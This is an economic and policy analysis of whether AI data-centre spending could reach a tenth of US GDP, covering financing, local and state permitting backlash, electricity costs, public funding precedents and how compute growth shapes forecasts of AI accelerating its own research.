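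All of this depends on companies investing rationally. If they are wrong about AI, B measures their optimism rather than productivity. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be making a collective mistake, as telecoms companies did in the 1990s when they laid too much fibre. Managers could also be too cautious, in which case B is too low. The model also assumes that financing adjusts without friction, so it can't show whether lenders would fund the companies' plans.

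Wall Street's forecasts imply much lower spending than a tenth of GDP. Goldman Sachs calculated that analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales imply AI investment of $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, or growth of about 16% a year. The 2031 figure would be 1% of world output.

### Shareholders and lenders in late 2026

Shareholders have supplied large sums so far. On 19 November, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week, then rose to about 45% above it by 4 December. Swings that large suggest that investors have little idea what the company is worth, but enough of them wanted shares to supply the $81 billion.

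Anthropic's prospectus includes plans to spend $518 billion in the coming years, Eisenhammer reports. The $81 billion from the record offering covers less than a sixth of that, and it would last nine days if the United States were spending a tenth of GDP on data centres.

OpenAI gives investors more reason to worry. Its annualised revenue barely changed between late September and late November, although the company says it is growing rapidly. Revenue nearly tripled over the year, so two flat months could easily be a blip. But in the third quarter OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. It spends about twice what it takes in, so it constantly needs new money, and a longer pause in growth would make that money harder to raise.

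Credit markets seem calmer than a year ago. In PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now* (2026), the data-centre finance analyst Arun says he worries less about a lot of debt falling due at once, because developers have started selling long-term bonds. Investors treat the largest hyperscalers' bonds more like government debt than a bet on AI. He still worries about loans that outlast the chips and about depending on so few companies.

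*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, called the risks to financial stability moderate. It also noted that share prices had risen far beyond what debt markets implied. The two can be consistent, because shareholders' gains have no upper limit if AI succeeds, whereas lenders never earn more than their interest. A high share price is therefore weak evidence that lenders will supply trillions.

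Borrowing on this scale may also raise interest rates for everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis* links AI financing to US government bond yields approaching levels last seen before the 2008 crisis. Government borrowing and inflation also affect yields, so AI's contribution is uncertain. But higher rates would raise the revenue every data centre must earn.

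### Why rivals might spend too much

Suppose leadership in AI is worth $1 trillion to the company that wins it, and five companies each believe they have a 40% chance. Each can justify spending up to $400 billion, so together they might spend $2 trillion on a $1 trillion prize. Even if each correctly put its chances at 20%, together they could still spend the full $1 trillion. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, which showed that winner-take-all research races lead companies to invest more in total than would be best for them as a group.

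To test how much this might matter, Wachter and Wachter treated each company as though it expected to be the sole survivor, although at most one could be. The productivity gain needed to justify each company's spending then ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. So the companies would still need large gains from AI even if each expected no competition.

The prospect of recursive self-improvement intensifies the race. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, told a summit in August that this prospect was a "key part of the investment thesis", according to Eisenhammer. If the first laboratory to achieve self-sustaining acceleration left the others far behind, second place might be worth very little. A company that believed this could rationally accept poor expected returns on its next data centre to avoid losing its existing business.

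Lenders have much less reason than the companies to put money into the AI race. A bondholder receives the same interest whether Alphabet wins or comes third, and loses money only if Alphabet can't pay. Rivalry can therefore explain why companies spend all their own cash, but it explains less as they rely more on other people's money. For spending to reach a tenth of GDP, lenders would have to expect enough revenue to repay them.

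### The argument that this is a bubble

Storm, writing at the end of 2025, thinks the revenue will never come, because competition from cheap Chinese models will force prices down while computing costs keep rising. DeepSeek's R1 cost users $0.14 per million tokens, against $7.50 for OpenAI's o1. The cost of producing a token had fallen 98% in under three years, but models were using far more tokens to answer each question. Storm also expects chips to become obsolete within two or three years, leaving companies with debts on equipment that no longer earns much.

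He is also suspicious of circular deals. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips, and owns part of CoreWeave, a computing company that also buys them. Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032, in a $6.3 billion deal described in Chicago Booth's analysis. Such deals are harmless if paying customers eventually arrive, since the supplier is then helping its buyers to expand. Until then, some of the industry's sales are funded by its own investments.

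Storm thought that making models larger had stopped improving them much and that customers would lose interest, but models have improved considerably since then and the leading laboratories' revenue has multiplied. However, his points about price competition and short-lived chips don't depend on AI being useless.

Eisenhammer's report gives a more cautious version of the argument, mainly about timing. JP Morgan estimated that US productivity would have to grow 3–5% a year for a decade to justify Nvidia's valuation alone, compared with the 1.75% the Congressional Budget Office expects. The consultancy Bain concluded that savings in existing markets wouldn't be enough, and that AI companies need more than $4.2 trillion of new revenue over the next five years. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle says earlier technologies usually took 10 to 50 years to raise productivity. But a chip bought in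 2026 will probably be worth very little by 2032.

The most plausible way for the boom to fail seems to be that revenue arrives after the loans fall due. A delay of three years, for example, could cause investors heavy losses even if AI turned out to be as valuable as its supporters expect.

### What a crash would do to compute

The data centres would mostly keep running even if their owners went bankrupt. Electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs about $600 million a year at $70 per megawatt-hour, or 1.5% of the $41 billion it cost to build, so creditors would do better to rent out the chips cheaply than to switch them off. Trains likewise kept running after the Panic of 1873 ruined many American railway owners. Laboratories that still had cash could run more experiments for the same money, but those that depended on new investors every few months might not survive.

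Total compute would also keep growing for a while, because most of the chips are new. Suppose that chip purchases, measured in computing power, have been growing 2.5-fold a year and that chips last four years. If purchases then halved and stayed at that level, the installed total would still grow by 27% in the first year, 17% in the second and 4% in the third. It would fall by 20% in the fourth year, when the last chips from the boom wore out.

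The wider economy would suffer sooner. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, expects the damage to come from falling share prices, which would make households spend less, and from lost orders for construction and equipment. Failing loans could add to the damage, but he finds that harder to assess. A recession would reduce the profits that hyperscalers use to buy chips, so even companies with little debt might cut back.

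American railways recovered from their crash, and the network grew from 164,000 miles of track in 1890 to a peak of 254,000 in 1916. Compute could recover too if AI kept improving, and cheap chips might help new uses to develop. But chipmakers who had just lost their customers would be slow to order new factories. Since a fab takes about four years to reach full output, chips could stay scarce for years after investors were willing to pay for them again.

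## Whether voters and governments will permit or fund the expansion

A company needs permission to build a data centre, usually from a town council and a state regulator. Households may then face higher electricity bills. If private investors won't supply a tenth of GDP, taxpayers would have to make up the difference. American voters began refusing permission in large numbers in 2026, when AI investment was still just over 2% of US GDP.

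### How residents stop a project

In February 2026, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, approved four rezonings covering about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Ohio lets residents challenge such decisions by petition, and a challenged ordinance generally can't take effect until voters approve it. Opponents collected enough signatures to put all four on the November ballot, so the developer faced months without secure zoning. The deal reportedly collapsed over the summer. Voters still overturned all four rezonings by about 80%, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026).

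The petition may not have been the only reason the deal collapsed, but the case shows that opponents can stop a project without proving that it would harm anyone. If they keep it uncertain for long enough, a developer whose customer is in a hurry will often look elsewhere.

Residents can stop projects that are nearly ready for construction. *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that Monterey Park, California, voted 86% to 14% for a ban that covered at least one such data centre. But in Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion project began weeks after residents voted against it. Developers have also started suing to overturn local refusals, and TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* describes some early victories.

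Data-centre cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and there were more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune (2026). In June, The Economist put the total value of projects cancelled over the three years at $85 billion. Counts that include delays are much larger. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in that quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months.

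Most of those 75 projects were delayed rather than cancelled, and some would have been delayed anyway. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to half of the world's data centres due in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment.

Local bans had also delayed little capacity by the autumn. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), an analysis from Dylan Patel's research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that only 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts of projects in places with local restrictions faced delay. Most of the other projects already had legal protection, or wouldn't need the affected approval until the restriction had expired.

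### When a whole state stops issuing permits

A developer turned away by one town can try another, but not if the whole state has paused construction. New York imposed the first statewide pause in July 2026, by executive order. It halts new data centres needing more than 50 megawatts for up to a year while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. More than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centres, were then seeking grid connections in the state, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Maine had come within one House vote of a statewide ban earlier in the year.

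Texas matters far more, because SemiAnalysis expects it to provide close to 30% of the capacity that the United States adds in 2028. In August, the state began auditing the queue for grid connections. Developers who planned to avoid the queue with their own gas turbines still needed environmental permits. On 21 September, Governor Greg Abbott told the state regulator to stop approving these permits, which left projects that still needed power with no quick way to get it. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes the pause as the latest of several attempts by Abbott to slow development before the election.

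The pause did not stop all permitting at first. Two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). The regulator then suspended the permits it had issued and shut down its automatic filing system (Sundeen, 2026, *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits*).

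Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a longer pause. In mid-November, after the grid audit ended, the regulator began reviewing permits again and soon approved a major one for SpaceX. Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) reports that Hinojosa still intends to impose a new moratorium in January. She wants it to last until the legislature passes protections for communities and household bills and ends tax incentives for data centres. The legislature meets until 31 May, so the new pause could last four or five months, or seven or eight if permits have to wait for the laws to take effect in late summer. Developers have about two months between the pauses to get permits approved.

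### How much capacity is at risk

Roughly three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in the 20 leading states in 2027 is already under construction, so Barkin and colleagues consider that year's capacity fairly safe. They expected another 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, and builders haven't started most of it.

That forecast is far higher than the other projections. Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario, for example, averages 23 gigawatts a year. At $41 billion per gigawatt, 62 gigawatts would cost about $2.5 trillion, or roughly 7% of US GDP in 2028, although companies would spend much of that in earlier years. If SemiAnalysis is right about what companies want to build, American spending could approach a tenth of GDP within a few years. State governments are among the few bodies that could prevent it.

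Before the election, Barkin and colleagues calculated that states with a pro-pause candidate for governor had about 30 gigawatts planned for 2028. The results seem to have come fairly close to their worst case. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counted 12 states where the winning or leading candidate had called for a pause. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) used figures from the data company Cleanview to report that 40% of all pending American capacity was in states whose newly elected governors had promised to stop or pause construction. Goldman Sachs estimated that 45% was in states likely to restrict construction.

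If all 30 gigawatts were delayed beyond 2028, builders would still add about 32 gigawatts that year, nearly as much as in 2027, so construction would only stop growing for a year. The actual delay would probably affect less capacity, because many projects have some of their permits and governors often do less than they promised as candidates. Investors took the threat seriously. On the Thursday after the vote, the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% and technology shares led a loss of $2.3 trillion in market value. But two weeks later investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares, so they were still willing to pay for more data centres.

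### What the midterms showed

Voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. News reports the next day counted 40 wins in 41 measures. By Lundry's tally, that side received 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts, approved an outright ban and recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the project.

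These towns are not a fair sample of the country, because measures get onto the ballot where somebody is angry enough to collect signatures, and 21 of the 47 were in Ohio. But wider polls show the same tendency, though they differ on how strong it is.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll, November | A new data centre in the voter's own community | 76% would oppose it |
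| Rasmussen Reports, November | Construction of a data centre locally | 57% would oppose it |
| Bowling Green State University, October, Ohio only | A temporary ban on new data-centre construction | 71% in favour |
| AP-NORC, October | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

The 19-point gap between NBC's figure and the one in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* is too large to be due to chance. The pollsters questioned different samples and may have offered different answer options, such as "unsure". Wording also affected the ballot measures, where the restrictive side averaged 76% when the text included the words "data center" and 64% when it didn't. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where the measure was about reviewing large industrial projects in general.

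It is harder to tell how many people chose their representatives because of data centres. In the NBC poll, reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026), 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) takes the exit polls at face value. Lundry disagrees, arguing that voters cared about the cost of living and that data centres were the part of it they could see. The NBC question can't settle this, because it combines AI with data centres and because people tend to say yes when asked whether something mattered to them.

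The Democratic victories are weak evidence in any case. Barkin and colleagues tracked 20 nominees for governor, of whom nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted conditions. Each group was split about evenly between the parties, so a Republican wave would also have produced many restrictions.

The disagreement between Lundry and Reason matters in practice because companies can reimburse voters who mainly object to paying more for electricity, but a discount on the bill won't win over voters who object to AI.

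### Electricity bills

A data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a local network costs $1 billion a year to run and its customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the wires. A new data centre then uses another 2 billion kilowatt-hours. If connecting it adds $100 million a year to the network's costs, everyone's charge falls to 9.2 cents, because the total is spread over more kilowatt-hours. If connecting it adds $300 million a year, the charge rises to 10.8 cents. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $80 less in the first case and about $80 more in the second.

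Regulators can avoid the increase by making the data centre pay for its own upgrades, as New York plans to do. They also have to decide who pays if a utility builds the lines and the data centre then closes or never opens. Residents often assume that they will pay. One told local media that the cost goes to "the consumers of the utility" and not to the developer (Fortune, 2026).

Data centres can also raise the price of electricity itself. Grid operators call on the cheapest power stations first, and the most expensive one they need generally sets the price for all of them. If a data centre makes the grid turn to one more old gas plant, every customer pays the higher price, including those hundreds of miles away.

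*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Ryan Wiser and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2025) compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that prices, after inflation, tended to fall where electricity use grew most. But many grids had spare capacity in those years, and the largest data centres hadn't opened. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, has since run short of capacity. It pays power stations in advance to be available, and its independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres raised that cost by $9.3 billion for 2025–26. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people in the area, though businesses pay part of it.

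The effect on electricity bills depends mostly on whether power supply keeps up with demand. If spending reached a tenth of GDP, supply would have to meet the needs of 80 gigawatts of new data centres a year, and it is unlikely to grow that fast without several years of higher prices.

AI companies could afford to compensate people. One percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre is $410 million, enough to give 100,000 households $4,100 each. For a planned A$3.7 billion data centre in Australia, the developer AirTrunk has offered the community A$37 million, also about 1%. Barkin and colleagues are not very worried about governors who want conditions rather than a pause, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change a cooling system and keep building.

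Compensating people is harder when the cost is spread across a whole country. AI demand has also made phones and computers more expensive, and no company is offering to refund the difference. A memory maker doesn't need public approval to sell to Nvidia instead of a phone company. People who dislike AI's effect on prices can vote against a data centre but not against these sales, which may be one reason data centres attract so much of the anger.

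### What taxpayers already contribute

Governments in the United States support data centres mostly through tax breaks. A 2025 federal law permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. The total deduction is the same as before, but it comes sooner. At a 21% tax rate and a 10% annual discount rate, deducting $100 of servers at once instead of over the usual six tax years is worth about $3, and even less to a company without profits.

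Most states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. At a rate of 6%, the exemption would save $336 million on the computing equipment for Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus, and more each time the owner replaced the chips. If every American purchase qualified for both tax breaks, they would be worth roughly $40 billion a year at the present rate of building, or a little over 0.1% of GDP. These sums are small for the companies, though large for a state budget, so states that withdraw the tax breaks, as New York is considering, will probably affect where data centres are built more than how many are built.

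Support for suppliers is more generous. The 2025 law raised the federal tax credit for new chip factories to 35% of their cost, provided construction starts by the end of 2026. The government also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, and the Department of Energy lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, which will supply Microsoft with electricity. Direct purchases of AI are smaller. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, and even the full $800 million is less than a thousandth of what the world is investing in AI this year.

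Loan guarantees could raise far more money, because they cost the government nothing unless borrowers default. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee for AI financing, but withdrew the idea within a day after heavy criticism. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be no federal bailout. This happened a year before the midterm elections, under an administration friendly to the industry.

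Paying for the expansion directly would be even harder for the government. Raising data-centre spending from 2% to 10% of GDP with public money would take nearly half of federal tax revenue. Borrowing the money would raise the yearly deficit from about 6% of GDP to 14%, a level the United States has reached only during the world wars and the pandemic.

### What earlier programmes had going for them

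Governments have nevertheless spent this much before, on defence.

| US programme | Approximate share of GDP in its peak year |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 0.4% |
| Defence in the Vietnam War (1968) | 9% |
| Defence in the Korean War (1953) | 14% |
| Defence in the Second World War (1945) | 37% |
| Defence in 2025, for comparison | 3% |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo, which advocates of a national AI programme often cite, were too small to show much about whether a country would spend a tenth of GDP on data centres. They also aren't good evidence of public enthusiasm. The Manhattan Project was secret, so voters had no opinion of it. Throughout the 1960s, most Americans told pollsters that Apollo wasn't worth what it cost, except around the time of the first landing. Congress could fund it anyway because people had to give up little for a programme that took 0.4% of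 GDP.

The Korean War is a much closer match. American defence spending rose from about 5% of GDP in 1950 to 14% in 1953, a slightly larger increase than AI investment would now need to reach 10%. Defence spending then stayed near 10% for the rest of the decade, in peacetime. Voters accepted this after North Korea, with Soviet backing, invaded South Korea. Congress raised taxes, including one on excess profits, and the government controlled prices and wages for part of the war, so people could see that companies weren't simply getting rich at their expense.

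Defence spending also created jobs. The Second World War ended mass unemployment, and weapons factories and bases spread federal money across nearly every state. Data centres create many construction jobs but need few staff once they open, and the return on the investment depends largely on how much AI can do of the work employers now pay people to do. A government would be asking voters to consume less so that companies could build machines that might take their jobs. Voters might agree if they expected a share of the proceeds, but no one has offered them a share nearly large enough.

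### China, the Gulf and Europe

China's leaders don't need to win local referendums, and the country builds power stations faster than any other. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, although much of that was solar and wind, which don't run all the time. Bank of America estimated Chinese AI investment in 2025 at up to $98 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP, with over half coming from the government. American export controls have left China short of advanced chips, and this shortage probably limits its spending more than the government does. With enough chips, China might be the large economy best able to spend a tenth of GDP on data centres, since it already invests so much of its output and could move money from housing to computing.

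The Gulf states have cheap energy, large state investment funds and no competitive elections. The United Arab Emirates is planning a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would cost about $205 billion at American prices, or more than a third of the country's annual GDP. Spread over four years, the spending would equal nearly a tenth of GDP a year, including any share paid by foreign partners. But the six Gulf monarchies together produce only about $2.3 trillion a year. A tenth of that would buy five or six gigawatts a year, while the world is adding about 30. The Gulf states could host some of the projects that American towns reject, if the US government allowed the chips to be exported there.

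Europe is offering less money and faces some of the same opposition. In 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing sites. The €20 billion is about 0.1% of the EU's annual output. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and by then the country's grid operator had largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. It did so years before the American backlash, which suggests that resistance depends on how much is built rather than on American politics.

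### Whether rivalry would overcome the opposition

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicts that the US government will take charge of advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, once officials see it as decisive for national security. If so, today's arguments about rezoning would hardly matter, because a president who believed China was about to get ahead could build on federal land, guarantee loans and give data centres priority for turbines and transformers. The Korean War shows that a democracy that is frightened enough can commit another 9% of GDP within three years.

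Many Americans are frightened of AI itself. Stanciuc notes that polls in Iowa and Ohio found voters putting AI safety ahead of the AI race. In 1950, people could argue that spending more would make the country safer, but a voter who fears losing a job to AI, or people losing control of it, may think that faster progress increases the danger whichever country is ahead. Cunningham and colleagues also list politics among the forces that could substantially slow AI's deployment, even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration are met.

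Rivalry could plausibly get data centres permits and electricity, because national governments can bypass town councils and the cost to taxpayers would be modest. It seems much less likely to persuade governments to spend trillions of dollars of public money a year without something as alarming as an invasion. A Chinese model that was clearly ahead of every American one might have that effect. So far the rivalry has worried officials in Washington, but voters in Texas, which has more planned capacity than any other state, still elected a governor who promised to halt construction.

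## How forecasts of self-sustaining progress depend on compute and funding

Most forecasters combine the effects of money, factories and permits into one number, the growth rate of compute. Its effect on a forecast depends on what they assume about research. Slower growth in compute could delay later milestones by years if research needs ever more experiments, but it might delay them by only months if AI researchers can keep improving software on the chips they have.

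### Forecasts in which progress follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link METR's time horizon to compute with two equations:

H = F(A · T)

dA/dt ∝ E^λ · A^(1−β)

H is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute and E is experimental compute. F is an unknown function that turns A·T into a time horizon. The second equation is Jones's, with experimental compute as the only research input.

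Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, that rate levels off once E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. From then on, A grows r times as fast as E, where r is again λ/β. The adjustment has a half-life of months, so Whitfill and colleagues ignore it.

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Each percentage increase in A·T therefore kept producing the same percentage increase in H, although A·T itself rose enormously. That makes F a power function with a fixed exponent θ (theta), and

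growth of H = θ × (growth of T + r × growth of E)

If training and experiments keep their shares of a laboratory's research compute, the compute for each grows at the same rate, and the time horizon H grows at θ(1 + r) times that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of H.

The model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, because its second equation does not include AI researchers. Adding a million of them would change nothing in the model unless the number of chips also increased. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and offer the forecast only for a world in which compute is the bottleneck, or for the period before an explosion begins.

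Whitfill and colleagues tested the power function on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms are the same and only the training compute differs, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in 30 data points. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every Llama model on the same amount of text. Correcting for that raised the figure to 94.9%. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive. The test also doesn't cover the second equation, which is the contested one.

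The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% on the same tasks seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower growth.

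The same method can estimate how a ceiling on spending would slow progress. The number of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but purchases would grow only about 1.44-fold a year once spending stopped rising as a share of GDP. The continuous annual growth rate would fall from 1.19 to 0.36, making doubling times about 3.3 times longer. METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, would then double every 14 months. Extending it from tasks that take a person a week to tasks that take a year would take 6.6 years instead of two.

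That long-run effect would arrive gradually, because growth in the installed stock of chips slows later than growth in purchases, and leading laboratories can take a larger share of the stock for a while. Epoch AI notes that growth in these laboratories' compute would eventually depend more directly on total chip production. An extension of the model includes researchers alongside compute as contributors to research effort. If researchers supply a third of that effort, r is 1, and their number keeps tripling every year while compute growth slows, doubling times lengthen about 2.4-fold.

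In the model, if American spending levels off at a tenth of GDP instead of 2%, and the extra dollars buy compute at the same price, laboratories end up with five times as much compute. That equals 4.4 years of growth at 1.44-fold a year, so every milestone after the levelling-off arrives about that much earlier. Raising world spending from 0.8% to a tenth of GDP would bring milestones forward by nearly seven years. Scarce memory and factory capacity would reduce both figures.

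The steady growth behind the derivation has not lasted. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found time horizons doubling about every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, twice as fast as the original seven-month trend. Growth in training compute did not speed up to match, so something else must have raised the return on compute. The forecast depends on whether that was a one-off improvement in training methods or the start of AI doing the research.

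### The AI Futures model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) allows for both possibilities. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues built it to replace the models behind *AI 2027*, their scenario of very rapid AI progress. The model has three stages. AI first takes over all of a laboratory's coding. It then matches the best human researcher at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill known as research taste. Finally, it improves itself without human help.

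Compute matters at every stage. Before coding is fully automated, time horizons depend on effective compute, so slower growth in chips delays full automation. Afterwards, automated coders can write experiments far faster than the laboratory can run them, so further gains in coding matter less and less. Better research taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment.

With Lifland's central parameters, the new model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the comparable version of the old model. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for about one of those years, and counting experimental compute as a research input, which the old model left out, accounts for another. Compute is therefore responsible for less than half of the delay. About two years come from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding, and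 the remaining year comes from other parameter changes.

Lifland and his colleagues measure self-sustaining progress by whether their model produces a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the last through better taste alone, with no extra compute or improvement in coding. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. That figure is within Davidson's 10–40% range for a large software-only jump, although the two measure different things.

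Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, ten take six and a half years. If each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, as assumed in the *AI 2027* model, ten take less than ten months. In the slower case, a laboratory could speed up progress by buying chips, so the growth of compute would matter greatly. In the faster case, all ten doublings would be complete before anyone could finish a new data centre.

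Because compute keeps growing in the model, progress continues even when the feedback loop is weak, and very slow outcomes are less common than in the old version. In some simulations, though, the acceleration still fizzles out, and superintelligence arrives only after compute has grown further. Kokotajlo suggests that if full automation comes late, the acceleration that follows could be extremely fast, because laboratories will have accumulated a vast stock of chips by then. In that case, slow compute growth early on would delay automation but wouldn't make the later acceleration gradual.

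Many of the parameters are guesses, as the developers say, and changing the assumed growth rates can move a forecast by a decade. Kokotajlo's preferred date for an automated coder is 2030. His version of the model gives 2034 if time horizons grow exponentially instead of faster, but 2030 again if they double about every four months, as they have recently. An older model by Davidson, which started from compute, originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute then grew and algorithms improved faster than he had expected, and with updated inputs the model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

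### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop directly instead of forecasting dates. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

(returns to research) × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

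They set the returns to research at 1. Judging by past models, the last term is 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. For progress to sustain itself, the middle term, which is the gain in research productivity from one extra point, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, each extra point leads to improved algorithms that add roughly one more point.

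Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models to estimate how much each additional point has sped up engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is ln 4 / 16, or 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

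The 9% figure is probably too high as a measure of research effort. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and staff time is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as in one model by Ryan Greenblatt, the figure drops to about 5%. Some of the gain also came from running many more coding agents, which takes inference compute and would have been harder with a fixed stock of chips.

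The threshold could also be too high. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns to research are about 2 and the threshold drops to just under 8%. The unadjusted 9% would then exceed it, but the adjusted 5% would not.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the middle term that relies less on what staff say. If AI labour is inference compute adjusted for quality, the rise in research effort per ECI point equals γ × S, where γ (gamma) measures how much inference compute one extra point is worth and S is the share of research spending that goes on inference. Published estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. For the rise to reach 15% per point, inference would have to take up half of a laboratory's research spending if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. The actual share is probably still well below half.

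There are good reasons to think the figure is rising. An average over 16 points hides any change within that range, and early models contributed almost nothing to research. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by autumn 2026, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times with internal models. If those models had gained eight or nine points since the spring, in line with the industry's recent 14 points a year, the rise from 4 to 12 times would be worth about 13% per point, or 7% after the adjustment for labour's weight. Anthropic's models have probably improved faster than the industry's, which would lower both percentages. This rough estimate rests on people's impressions, but it suggests that the loop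 has strengthened and may not be far below the threshold.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measurement, based on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index (AECI), was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

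*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up in AI progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present speed-up to help from AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

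Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even people who could see the evidence found several plausible interpretations for much of it.

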